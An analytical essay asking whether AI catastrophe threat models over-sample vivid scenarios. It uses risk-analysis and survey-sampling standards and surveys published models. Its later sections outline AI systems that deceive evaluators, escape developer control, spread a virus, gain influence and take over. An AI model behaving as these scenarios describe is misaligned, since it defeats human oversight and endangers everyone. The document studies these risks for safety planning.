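# Do AI catastrophe threat models cluster around a few vivid scenarios?

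## Threat models, scenarios and the charge of clustering

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) covers harms on the scale of a nation or all of humanity, such as human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over events, or an AI-assisted attack that kills millions. No such catastrophe has happened, so the people who work to prevent one have no past cases to learn from. They rely on threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, from its causes to the damage. AI companies, governments and academics use threat models to decide what to test for and guard against.

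Several researchers have complained that too many threat models concern a few dramatic cases, especially AI systems that quickly seize control, and too few concern slower and messier ways for things to go wrong. Others hold nearly the opposite view. They disagree partly because people use the terms "threat model", "scenario" and "risk" loosely.

### What a threat model contains

In the slide deck *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. The development model describes how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Shah loosely means any powerful AI system. The risk model describes how that system then leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

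Shah shows why a threat model needs both parts with two examples that each lack one. The first is an AI that maximises some fixed measure of value and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building systems that optimise less hard or that learn their goals from human behaviour. But nobody can say how likely the danger is without an account of how anyone would come to build such a system. The second example is large language models. They are a plausible route to AGI, but until someone describes what goes wrong with them, researchers can't tell which remedy to work on. Shah's own threat model has both parts. Neural networks develop general skills by training on many different tasks. The world then changes, for example through a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want.

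Other researchers have also used the test. *Threat Model Literature Review* praises a well-known argument about power-seeking AI for being broken into separate claims, which makes probabilities easier to estimate, but criticizes it for having no development model.

A scenario is one specified course of events, with its assumptions stated, while a threat model usually covers a family of scenarios. The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, which follows a series of AI models that each help to build the next, until one deceives its makers and passes its bad aims to its successor.

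Readers often take a scenario like this for a forecast, and the team encouraged that reading by calling the work their "best guess", a description reproduced in Manuel's *AI 2027*, a forum post that introduced it. Yet in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story in detail is useful even if that story is unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for when AI begins to improve itself explosively had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

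A probability estimate, by contrast, is a number that someone assigns to an event. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, distinguish scenario building, which traces a path from hazard to harm, from risk estimation, which assigns likelihoods and amounts of damage to the steps of that path. They find that analysts often do the two separately. Many threat models omit probabilities by design. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, says that he is not describing the most probable future. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention. His threat model is also conditional on two assumptions, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow.

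These distinctions are harder to keep clear because the word "risk" has several meanings. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds at least four in use: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Someone who calls AI takeover the greatest risk may mean that it would be the worst outcome or that it is the most likely one.

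The scenario set is the group of scenarios that a planner or field actually studies. The scenario space is every combination of assumptions that could be true, with each scenario as one point in it. Suppose that only three things could vary: whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes fast or slowly, and whether one actor or many cause it. The space would have eight regions, and a set that filled only two of them would be clustered. The real space is far larger, and nobody has mapped all of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An audit of the literature cannot reveal which events of the third kind are missing.

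### Four stories

Four outlines give an idea of how far apart the points in this space can lie.

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize decisive control before anyone can respond. The computer scientist Boaz Barak retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). An AI called Sable copies itself out of its developer's control and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent and finally to make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

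People could lose control to AI gradually, without a plot or a sudden jump in AI ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms, governments and cultural producers replacing people with AI because it is more competitive, while those that refuse fall behind. Once states and economies no longer depend on human work, the pressure on them to serve human needs weakens, and over the years people lose the means to steer them.

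A catastrophe could also come from AI that does exactly what its owners ask. A small group, perhaps a government turning on its opponents, could use AI systems that never leak, resign or blow the whistle as human officials might. *AI 2027* includes a milder version, in which the AI is safe and power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

The last threat model is mass harm through misuse, in which AI gives people the expertise they lacked to kill on a large scale. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters asked in private said their greatest worry was a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop.

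### The charge, and two complaints that pull the other way

The strongest version of the clustering charge combines three claims made by different authors. The first is that researchers have concentrated on a small part of the scenario space, where catastrophe has a recognisable moment and culprit. The second is that they have done so partly because such scenarios are vivid, meaning concrete, dramatic and easy to picture, which is different from being probable. The third is that tests and safeguards are designed around these scenarios, which leaves the rest of the space undefended.

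Kasirzadeh makes the fullest academic case for the first step. She contrasts the "decisive" catastrophes of the conventional literature with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She attributes part of the imbalance to definitions, quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and does not apply it to a series of events that add up to something bad. That definition excludes a slow accumulation of harms before any evidence is examined.

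*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that vivid scenarios may draw more attention because a decisive event gives people a concrete way to imagine the danger, whereas harm that builds up through many separate decisions may have no such focal point. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it doesn't establish that vividness, rather than some better reason, produced the present mix of threat models.

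Kulveit and colleagues say that two scenarios, deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want), have motivated most research on existential risk from AI, including work on keeping AI systems honest and frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities. If they are right, threat models cluster around misuse as well as sudden takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes nearly the same two pathways and calls misaligned AI the more prominent concern. Similarly, the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either weaponise AI or lose control of it.

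These are informed impressions, not counts. Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Kulveit and colleagues each introduce a slower or more complicated threat model, and papers that introduce a new idea nearly always begin by saying that others have overlooked it. The categories are also imprecise. AI Impacts, a research group, says in its reference page *Scenarios and supporting arguments* that control of the future by malign AI agents "appears to be the most discussed extinction scenario", but its version of that scenario includes slow routes as well as fast ones. The literature may also have changed since the charge was first made. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) already lists both gradual and sudden loss of control among six commonly discussed risks. The gradual accounts have since gained enough of a following to attract a rebuttal, *Why do we need social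 singularity?* (2026), which describes their forecasts as rather unlikely.

Barak writes on Windows on Theory that much of the discussion has focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will instead be a "hot mess" of job losses, a frightening but limited attack, panicky restrictions and an arms race, none of them fatal alone. He compares this to the outbreak of the First World War. If his guess is even roughly right, the most likely kind of failure is also the hardest to write down as a scenario.

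Critics of the whole field make a more hostile version of the charge. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. They want attention to shift from the worst possible consequences to how AI is embedded in society now. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, want more work on existential catastrophe, but of a different kind.

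Others see too few scenarios. AI Impacts lists, among the general arguments against worrying about AI, a shortage of concrete scenarios that seem plausible and realistic. Shah, who does worry, told his audience that "we don't yet have compelling examples" of his two kinds of model. In *My AGI Threat Model*, the researcher Steven Byrnes cites a similar request from Ben Garfinkel for a picture of the risk "grounded in reality", and responds with a story that runs from the building of AGI to the accident. Carpenter and colleagues want such stories produced routinely. They would base the process on a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday.

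Writers who prefer to stay abstract often answer the complaint about missing detail with a chess analogy, in which a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the complaint is compatible with the charge of clustering, because writers can keep returning to the same outcome while seldom describing how it would come about.

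The complaint that planners should concentrate on the worst case does contradict the charge of clustering. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) disputes a version that it reports as popular in the AI safety community, which holds that the field should work only on existential risks because they have the highest stakes. Kaj Sotala argues more mildly in *Some conceptual highlights* that planners must take an extreme case into account as long as it has a plausible chance of coming true. He adds that it would probably be a mistake to think only about superintelligence, since an AI with just enough ability to take over the world would be dangerous too. To people who reason this way, concentrating on takeover scenarios may be a sensible use of effort.

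### Why the make-up of the set matters

AI companies use threat scenarios to decide which tests to run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes company policy that staff develop threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome, identify the capabilities that would let an attacker carry them out, and design new assessments when they find new scenarios. This procedure is likely to leave a harm untested if nobody has written a scenario for it.

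A safeguard against one threat can make another worse, not just leave it unaddressed. Barak gives the example of access to powerful models. Someone worried about misuse has reason to restrict access to governments and trusted parties, while someone worried about a power grab has reason to spread it widely, so that courts, journalists and ordinary citizens have strong AI as well. A planner who considers only misuse and rogue AI will see the benefits of restriction and miss much of its downside.

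Warning signs differ just as much. Someone who expects a sudden takeover will look for deception in laboratory tests. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the sign would be in the national accounts. Labour's share of US output, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, would drift towards zero while total output boomed, and the boom could hide the decline.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 national planning scenarios to draw up a list of the capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that this skewed the list towards terrorist threats at the expense of others. They see the same danger for AI, where prevention policy rests on a relatively small number of specific threat models.

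Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, observe that the range of possible AI harms is so wide that every modelling effort has to cover only a narrow subset, and may therefore underestimate the total. They also found no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established taxonomies of attack, and for loss of control there are no historical cases to check it against.

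## What would count as over-sampling

A kind of scenario is over-sampled when it gets more study than a stated standard justifies. This is hard to judge if nobody can say when a set of scenarios is sufficient. If 40% of all work on AI catastrophe concerned sudden takeover, for example, that might be too much, about right or too little, depending on the standard. At least four standards are reasonable, and they often lead to different conclusions.

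### Risk as a list of scenarios

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Each scenario is a category. For example, "pipe break" in a nuclear plant covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the same event will count twice. This condition can be hard to meet for AI scenarios. The story of Sable, the AI that spreads a virus to gain power, could count as a takeover or as an engineered pandemic.

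*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. It finds that published risk scenarios tend to cover one domain at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom follow the whole path from hazard to harm. Anyone auditing the field therefore has to work with a very incomplete list of scenarios.

### Four standards

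The simplest standard is probability. An auditor divides a class's share of attention by its share of the total probability of catastrophe:

over-sampling ratio = share of attention ÷ share of probability

A ratio of 1 means that a scenario's share of attention matches its share of probability. If sudden takeover had 40% of the attention and 20% of the probability, its ratio would be 2. The ratio's weakness is that it leaves out severity, so an attack that kills a million people counts as much as human extinction.

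An auditor can correct for this by multiplying each probability by the harm. The product is the expected damage, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives as a common definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick think this definition is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

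The product is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Officials put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, which makes 0.0034 expected deaths a year for each reactor. They got this probability by polling experts, and they admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly. If the experts' estimate was a thousand times too low, the figure is 3.4. The problem is worse for extinction. If someone counts extinction as a thousand times worse than each other catastrophe on the list, the method gives it about 91% of the attention even if it has only 1% of the probability.

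Another possible standard is how much further study would change decisions. Kaplan and Garrick insist that the purpose of risk analysis is always to inform a decision. Whether a safer reactor design is worth its extra cost depends on what else the money could buy, and they suggest that spending it on car safety or drinking water might reduce risk more. The same reasoning applies to research time. A likely and terrible scenario may deserve no more study if everyone already agrees on what to do about it, while a less likely one may deserve a lot if a single finding could reverse a policy. This is probably the right standard in principle, but it is the hardest to apply because an auditor has to estimate what studies would find before anyone has done them.

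Finally, planners could spread their attention evenly over the scenario space. In a 2012 paper for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, Paul Davis compares two strategies that both succeed in the standard case, the agreed scenario against which an organisation tests its plans by default. Only one also succeeds over much of the remaining space, but a planner who looks only at the standard case can't tell them apart. Spreading attention evenly requires no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody agrees on them, but the result depends on how the analyst divides up the scenarios. With three classes (takeover, gradual loss of control and misuse), misuse gets a third of the attention. If the analyst splits misuse into biological, chemical and cyber attacks, its share rises to three fifths.

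### What survey statisticians do

Statisticians who design surveys have a similar problem. They can afford to question only some of a population, so they divide it into classes, or strata, and must decide how many people to sample from each. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) shows that, when every observation costs the same, the best sample size for class i is proportional to

W_i × σ_i

where W_i is the class's share of the population and σ_i is its standard deviation, a measure of how much its members differ. If all members of a class are alike, one observation is enough. If they vary widely, a small sample may be far off.

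Cochran's example estimates the total population of 64 large American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. The true total was 19.6 million. A simple random sample has a standard error (roughly how far the estimate typically misses) of about 2.4 million. Dividing the cities into the 16 largest and the other 48, and sampling each group in proportion to the number of cities in it, reduces the error to 1.37 million. Taking 12 cities from each group reduces it to 1.04 million. The largest cities are only a quarter of the list, but their sizes vary so much more that the formula for minimizing the error allocates 51% of the sample to them.

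To apply this to threat models, let W be the probability of a class of catastrophe, given that some catastrophe happens, and σ the spread of outcomes within that class. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and spreads of 3, 1 and 1. The products Wσ are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.4, so the classes should get about 43%, 36% and 21% of the effort. Class A's share of the effort should be more than twice its share of the probability, so a ratio of 2 on the probability standard does not prove over-sampling.

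The table adds an invented harm for each class (6, 2 and 1) and shows the result of applying each rule to a field that gives class A 40% of its attention.

| Rule | Share due to A | Share due to B | Share due to C | Ratio for A at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Probability × harm | 48% | 40% | 12% | 0.8 |
| Even spread | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Probability × spread of outcomes | 43% | 36% | 21% | 0.9 |

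The same 40% is double the right share under one rule and slightly too low under two others. The table leaves out the effect on decisions, which can't be calculated from these numbers. The sampling formula is only a rough substitute, because it minimises the error in an estimate of average harm, and a planner may care more about which safeguard to build.

Spread is also different from severity. If every possible takeover ended in extinction, the class would have no spread, and under the formula it would need hardly any further study, however terrible it was. Spread can justify the attention to takeover only if the possible outcomes differ widely, with some attempts failing, some leaving people alive without power and some killing everyone. Such variation is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

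When observations in one class cost more than in another, Cochran divides W × σ by the square root of the cost. If a scenario in class A costs four times as much to study as one in B or C, A's share of the scenarios falls from 43% to 27%, while its share of the budget rises from 43% to 60%. So even if a field divided its effort optimally, an auditor counting papers could conclude that A was under-sampled, while one counting money could conclude that it was over-sampled.

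The formula also assumes that the planner knows the spread within each class. Ho, Owen and Pan (2025) prove in *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable* that without this knowledge, nearly equal samples are the safest choice, because they limit the worst possible loss compared with a better-informed design. Suppose 30 random observations are to be divided among three classes. In the worst case, all the variation lies in one class, and a planner who knew this would put 28 of the 30 observations there. With ten observations in each class, the variance of the estimate is 2.8 times that planner's. If the samples follow the probabilities in the invented example (6, 15 and 9), it can be 4.7 times that planner's. This is the best argument for sampling the classes evenly, though it takes the boundaries between them as given.

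Ho and colleagues also tested unequal sampling on a model of river flooding. Conditions in the model are normal with a probability of 95%, and the other 5% covers three adverse combinations of high flow and a rough river bed. Using a method that spaces sample points evenly, they estimated the water's depth more precisely when they sampled the adverse conditions more often than they occur in the model. Engineers thus have good reasons to over-represent rare and dangerous cases, at least when they can model what would happen in each.

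### The case for concentrating on the worst

Some people in AI safety would put this arithmetic aside and study the worst case first, but they need to say which worst case they mean. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst case, which has the highest consequence physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst credible case, which must also be considered plausible. Hardly anyone would plan for everything that is physically possible, and planners who limit themselves to credible cases are still judging probabilities, though less openly.

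One of the argument's three premises is that some catastrophes are irreversible. People can recover and learn from a bad attack, but not from extinction. This is a strong reason to study irreversible outcomes before they happen. It is a weaker reason to study sudden ones, because a slow decline can also become irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Speed still matters, because a slow decline leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, but that time helps only if someone recognises the decline and still has the power to stop it.

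The second premise is an intelligent adversary. Reinforcing buildings doesn't change the probability of an earthquake, but an attacker looks for whatever the defenders have neglected, so a route that seems unlikely today may become the most likely one if nobody guards it. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modeling" for cases where someone, such as a terrorist or a cybercriminal, intends the harm. The premise also fits an AI system that schemes against its makers, but not harms that nobody intends, such as firms replacing their staff one by one. Where there is an adversary, the premise supports guarding many routes, because defenders who prepare mainly for the most dramatic attack give their opponent a reason to choose another.

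The argument depends most on its third premise, that safeguards against the worst case will also deal with milder ones, which military planners call lesser-included cases. This is sometimes true. A company that can protect its AI model from theft by a foreign government can probably protect it from ordinary criminals. But the premise fails when the smaller or slower harm calls for a different kind of safeguard.

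The nuclear industry found this out in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that regulators and companies, asking what the worst equipment failure could be, had studied the rupture of a huge cooling pipe at length and designed plants around it. They had come to believe that if they could control such a break, they need not worry about "less important" accidents. A large break demands a reaction so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it, but a small one may develop slowly, and the outcome may then depend on operators understanding what is happening, which those at Three Mile Island had not been trained to do.

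At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and an indicator light led the operators to believe that it had closed. The reactor lost coolant for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps came on automatically, as designed. But the operators, who had not prepared for a small break, feared that the system was filling with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been minor.

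Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, pointed out in a supplemental view that experts had known of, analysed and predicted this type of accident. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had described operators making the same mistake elsewhere and urged his company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. A scenario can be in the literature and still get too little attention to affect what anyone does.

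British planning for pandemics went wrong in a similar way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report found that planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations. Planners had also concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. Britain therefore had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly, which City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports as a major flaw. More influenza preparation of the same kind would not have produced one. The Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single "reasonable worst-case scenarios".

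The parallel for AI is gradual loss of control. Suppose a company can test its systems perfectly for deception and shut down any that misbehave. That would be a very good defence against sudden takeover. But honest, obedient systems would pass the test, and they could still take over the work of firms and ministries because they are better at it.

It is still reasonable to study worst cases. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for a wider range of risks. The mistake at Three Mile Island was to assume that the guarantees made it unnecessary to study the wider range of risks.

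### Judging without agreed probabilities

Three of the four standards need at least a rough idea of the probabilities, or of what further study would reveal, and all four need a list of what could happen, which is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a US government study of nuclear accidents, who said he worried less about the scenarios on the list than about "those you haven't thought of". They accept the point but deny that it is an argument against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete.

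Their remedy is to add a category called "other" for every scenario that nobody has listed, and to give it a probability like the rest. There is always some evidence for estimating that probability, namely that nothing in the category has happened yet. They take this into account using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For example, a thousand reactor-years without an unlisted accident make it unlikely that such accidents happen more than about three times per thousand reactor-years. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this method. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later relaxed the demand for completeness a little, asking for all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones".

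The remedy works less well for AI. Reactors change little from year to year, so a clean record is informative. AI systems change so fast that years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the more powerful systems to come. Estimating a probability for "other" also doesn't identify what to defend against, but it does affect the audit. If unlisted scenarios hold 30% of the probability and nobody looks for new ones, the listed scenarios get all of the attention with only 70% of the probability. They are then over-sampled as a group, with an average ratio of 1.4, however researchers divide their attention among them.

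Besides the missing scenarios, an auditor faces what Davis calls deep uncertainty, where people do not know the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. AI catastrophe arguably involves all three. The auditor can still make some progress by asking which verdicts hold under every reasonable set of numbers. Suppose informed people put sudden takeover's share of the probability anywhere from 5% to 40%. If it gets 30% of the attention, its ratio of attention to probability is between 0.75 and 6, and the auditor can't say whether that is too much. If it gets 60%, the ratio is at least 1.5, and everyone who accepts the probability standard must agree that it is over-sampled.

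They need not agree once the spread of outcomes is considered. If takeover's outcomes might vary up to five times as much as those of other catastrophes, the sampling formula could justify a share for takeover as high as 77%, and 60% would no longer count as over-sampling.

Neglect can be easier to establish than over-sampling. A class of scenarios might get 1% of the attention even though nobody puts its share of the probability below 5% or thinks its outcomes are less varied than the rest. That class is under-sampled by both the probability standard and the sampling formula, whichever estimates in that range the auditor uses. Anyone defending the 1% would have to show that the harm is comparatively slight or that more study would not change what people do.

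## Sorting the published threat models

To find which scenarios researchers neglect, an auditor must first sort the published ones. One way is to pick a few properties on which threat models differ, make a grid with a cell for each combination of their values, and put each published model in its cell. Researchers have sorted AI threat models several times, and their attempts help show which properties are worth using.

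### Earlier schemes

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent stories of AI takeover on three variables. Speed is whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow step by step. Polarity is whether one AI system takes over or many. Alignment is what goals the systems have and how they got them. Developers may have trained a system towards the wrong objective, or the system may have picked up some other goal during training. These variables distinguish the seven stories from one another, but the scheme covers only AI takeovers and leaves out terrorism, coups and wars.

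DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) sorts ten models of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe by their technical cause and their path to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming, where training rewards behaviour that the developers did not want; goal misgeneralisation, where the system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training; or both. The path runs through either an AI that seeks power or many interacting systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Five of the ten models combine both causes with a power-seeking AI, and two of the six possible combinations have no models.

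The DeepMind team took the crowding as a sign that researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. The route to a catastrophe from misaligned AI that its members thought most likely fell in the same crowded cell. Their interpretation is fair, since people may write similar stories because the evidence supports them. But the choice of models also mattered, because the team looked at the most popular writings in which the main danger is technical and left out those in which people make poor decisions about how to use AI.

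It is hard to know how finely to divide the models. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls the DeepMind classification inadequate because it blurs differences between the technical causes, and describes each model in more detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven dimensions, including whether an AI does harm by succeeding or failing at something, and whether the harm follows a straight causal line or emerges from feedback between parts of a system. Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 192 cells for the six risks in the paper. With so many cells, almost any collection of models will look well spread. The paper also includes three of the six risks partly because they represent distinct combinations of dimensions, so its table isn't evidence that the literature is varied.

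Kasirzadeh, by contrast, uses only two types, decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe comes abruptly from one superintelligent system, while an accumulative one comes slowly from many AI systems. These types tie speed to the number of actors, but the two can vary independently. For example, many systems might fail together in a week, or a single company might gather power over twenty years.

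### Four dimensions

A grid of four dimensions keeps these properties separate and has 24 cells, few enough for clusters to show.

Speed refers to how long it takes for people to lose the ability to recover. A threat model is sudden if this takes up to about two years and gradual if it takes longer. Years of preparation don't make a threat model gradual unless the damage builds up during those years.

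A threat model has one decisive actor if a single AI system (including its copies), company, government or group can cause the catastrophe on its own, and many if several have to act independently.

The source of harmful intent is the AI if a system works against people to gain or keep power, people if someone means to kill or seize power, and nobody if the harm is a by-product of other aims. This variable replaces Clarke and Martin's alignment variable, which applies only where AI systems are responsible for the harm. It follows *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, meant to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI itself.

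Merging their three human categories into "people" loses a useful distinction. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo points out that a biological weapon is a different problem when a state builds it than when terrorists do. Open access to AI models may help terrorists, but a state will have capable models anyway, and in that case open access could help the defenders. Keeping the three categories separate, however, would raise the number of cells to 40.

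A visible warning is an event or evidence that people could recognise before they lose the ability to recover, whether or not they act on it. Clarke and Martin discuss such "warning shots" but do not sort by them. Warnings deserve their own dimension because a planner can prepare a response to an expected warning, but must otherwise build in protection beforehand.

Two of the four dimensions also appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which describes loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from one AI system to many and from accidental to intentional.

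### Sixteen threat models

Eight of the models below date from before 2023 and come from Clarke and Martin's comparison and the DeepMind review, which together contain 14 different models. The table leaves out the other six: four from the review that focus on how a single system goes wrong in training, one that begins much like a story already in the table, and Kokotajlo's story of a single AI that slowly pulls ahead of its rivals. The table's remaining eight models date from 2024 or later. Some are included because they are well known, and others because they feature different culprits or come from 2026. The selection favors variety, so it probably understates how much the whole literature clusters.

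**A sudden takeover.** Ajeya Cotra's 2022 model, which *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises, assumes that companies race to build powerful AI, that training with human feedback on many tasks is enough to produce a system that can advance science, and that the companies take only basic precautions.

1. One company trains a model called Alex in a laboratory. Human evaluators reward it for being competent and for appearing safe.
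2. Alex becomes a creative planner that can pursue long-term goals.
3. It learns that it is an AI model, how its training works and what its evaluators like to see.
4. From then on, good behaviour is the best way to score well whatever Alex's goals are. The evaluators therefore learn little from seeing it behave well.
5. The company puts many copies of Alex to work on research and development. As they take over more of the work, human control slips.
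6. Taking power now serves Alex's goals better than obedience does. It defends its position against people who try to regain control, possibly by eliminating them.

Correcting bad behaviour may even add to the danger here, because it makes the company more confident without necessarily changing the AI's goal. The DeepMind reviewers thought the case for this threat model was strong under pessimistic but not implausible assumptions.

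Researchers have tested some of the steps. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies by how well their experiments measured what they were meant to measure. They judged strategic deception, which step 4 requires, "weakly plausible", a description of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They judged situational awareness, the knowledge in step 3, "weakly implausible", because the study with the best methods found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but could not separate a model's knowledge of itself from memorised text. However, the studies covered models only up to mid-2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already describes models that can tell a test from real use.

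Two other models have the same outline. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a single system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" (2022) adds a reason safeguards would fail at the same moment. A system's skills suddenly extend to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but the training that kept its goals in line does not. The DeepMind reviewers objected that the argument relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution.

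Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a gradual loss of control. In its "production web" stories, humanity dies out without any single human or machine being the cause.

1. A breakthrough lets companies automate one type of job, such as management. Competitors that refuse lose business, so nearly all of them adopt it.
2. The automated companies trade with one another and grow quickly. Some of them can manufacture almost anything from raw materials.
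3. Further software automates engineering and other work, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all human workers.
4. Goods become very cheap, so people have little reason to complain. But company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content, and regulators can't either.
5. People realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the companies are well defended, and people depend on them for their basic needs.
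6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

It doesn't matter which company moves first or which job is automated first, because competition pushes the rest in the same direction. Critch concludes that people should look for ways to interrupt these pressures as well as ways to fix individual AI systems. His critics reply that if every AI system did what its owner wanted, a failure like this would no longer threaten human existence. They disagree about whether owners who each control their own AI systems could still agree to stop.

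**A catastrophe driven by people.** One of Critch and Tsimerman's stories is a war between states.

1. Robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries need less from one another. Trade no longer restrains them, and they arm.
2. Militaries replace soldiers with drones. Human operators command the drones at first, but only AI can coordinate tens of millions of them at once, so it takes over nearly all of the control.
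3. Political leaders program "red lines" into the drones, and tighten them during negotiations to look tough.
4. One side crosses a line. The other side's drones counterattack automatically and cross a more serious line, which sets off a larger response.
5. Leaders who want to stop find it technically difficult, and they fear looking weak.
6. Automated conflicts spread, and the machines keep fighting as people die. The final war kills almost everyone.

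Every AI system in this story follows its instructions, so making AI more obedient would not help. The story requires governments to give up control over when to escalate, and to keep doing so even after they have seen the danger in smaller clashes.

Paul Christiano began *What failure looks like* (2019) with the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers, then wrote, "I think this is probably not what failure will look like". The complaint about a stereotyped catastrophe therefore dates back to at least 2019. In part I of his account, AI systems become very good at pursuing targets that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and society drifts away from what people value. In part II, some systems acquire a drive for influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. There are early scandals, such as an automated company stealing the money it manages. Later,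 a shock such as a war or natural disaster causes many systems to fail together, and people can't get rid of the ones that remain.

In Critch's "flash economy", a faster variant of the production web, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth among themselves. For a year people enjoy free housing and food while the systems influence the news, and by the second year resistance is hopeless.

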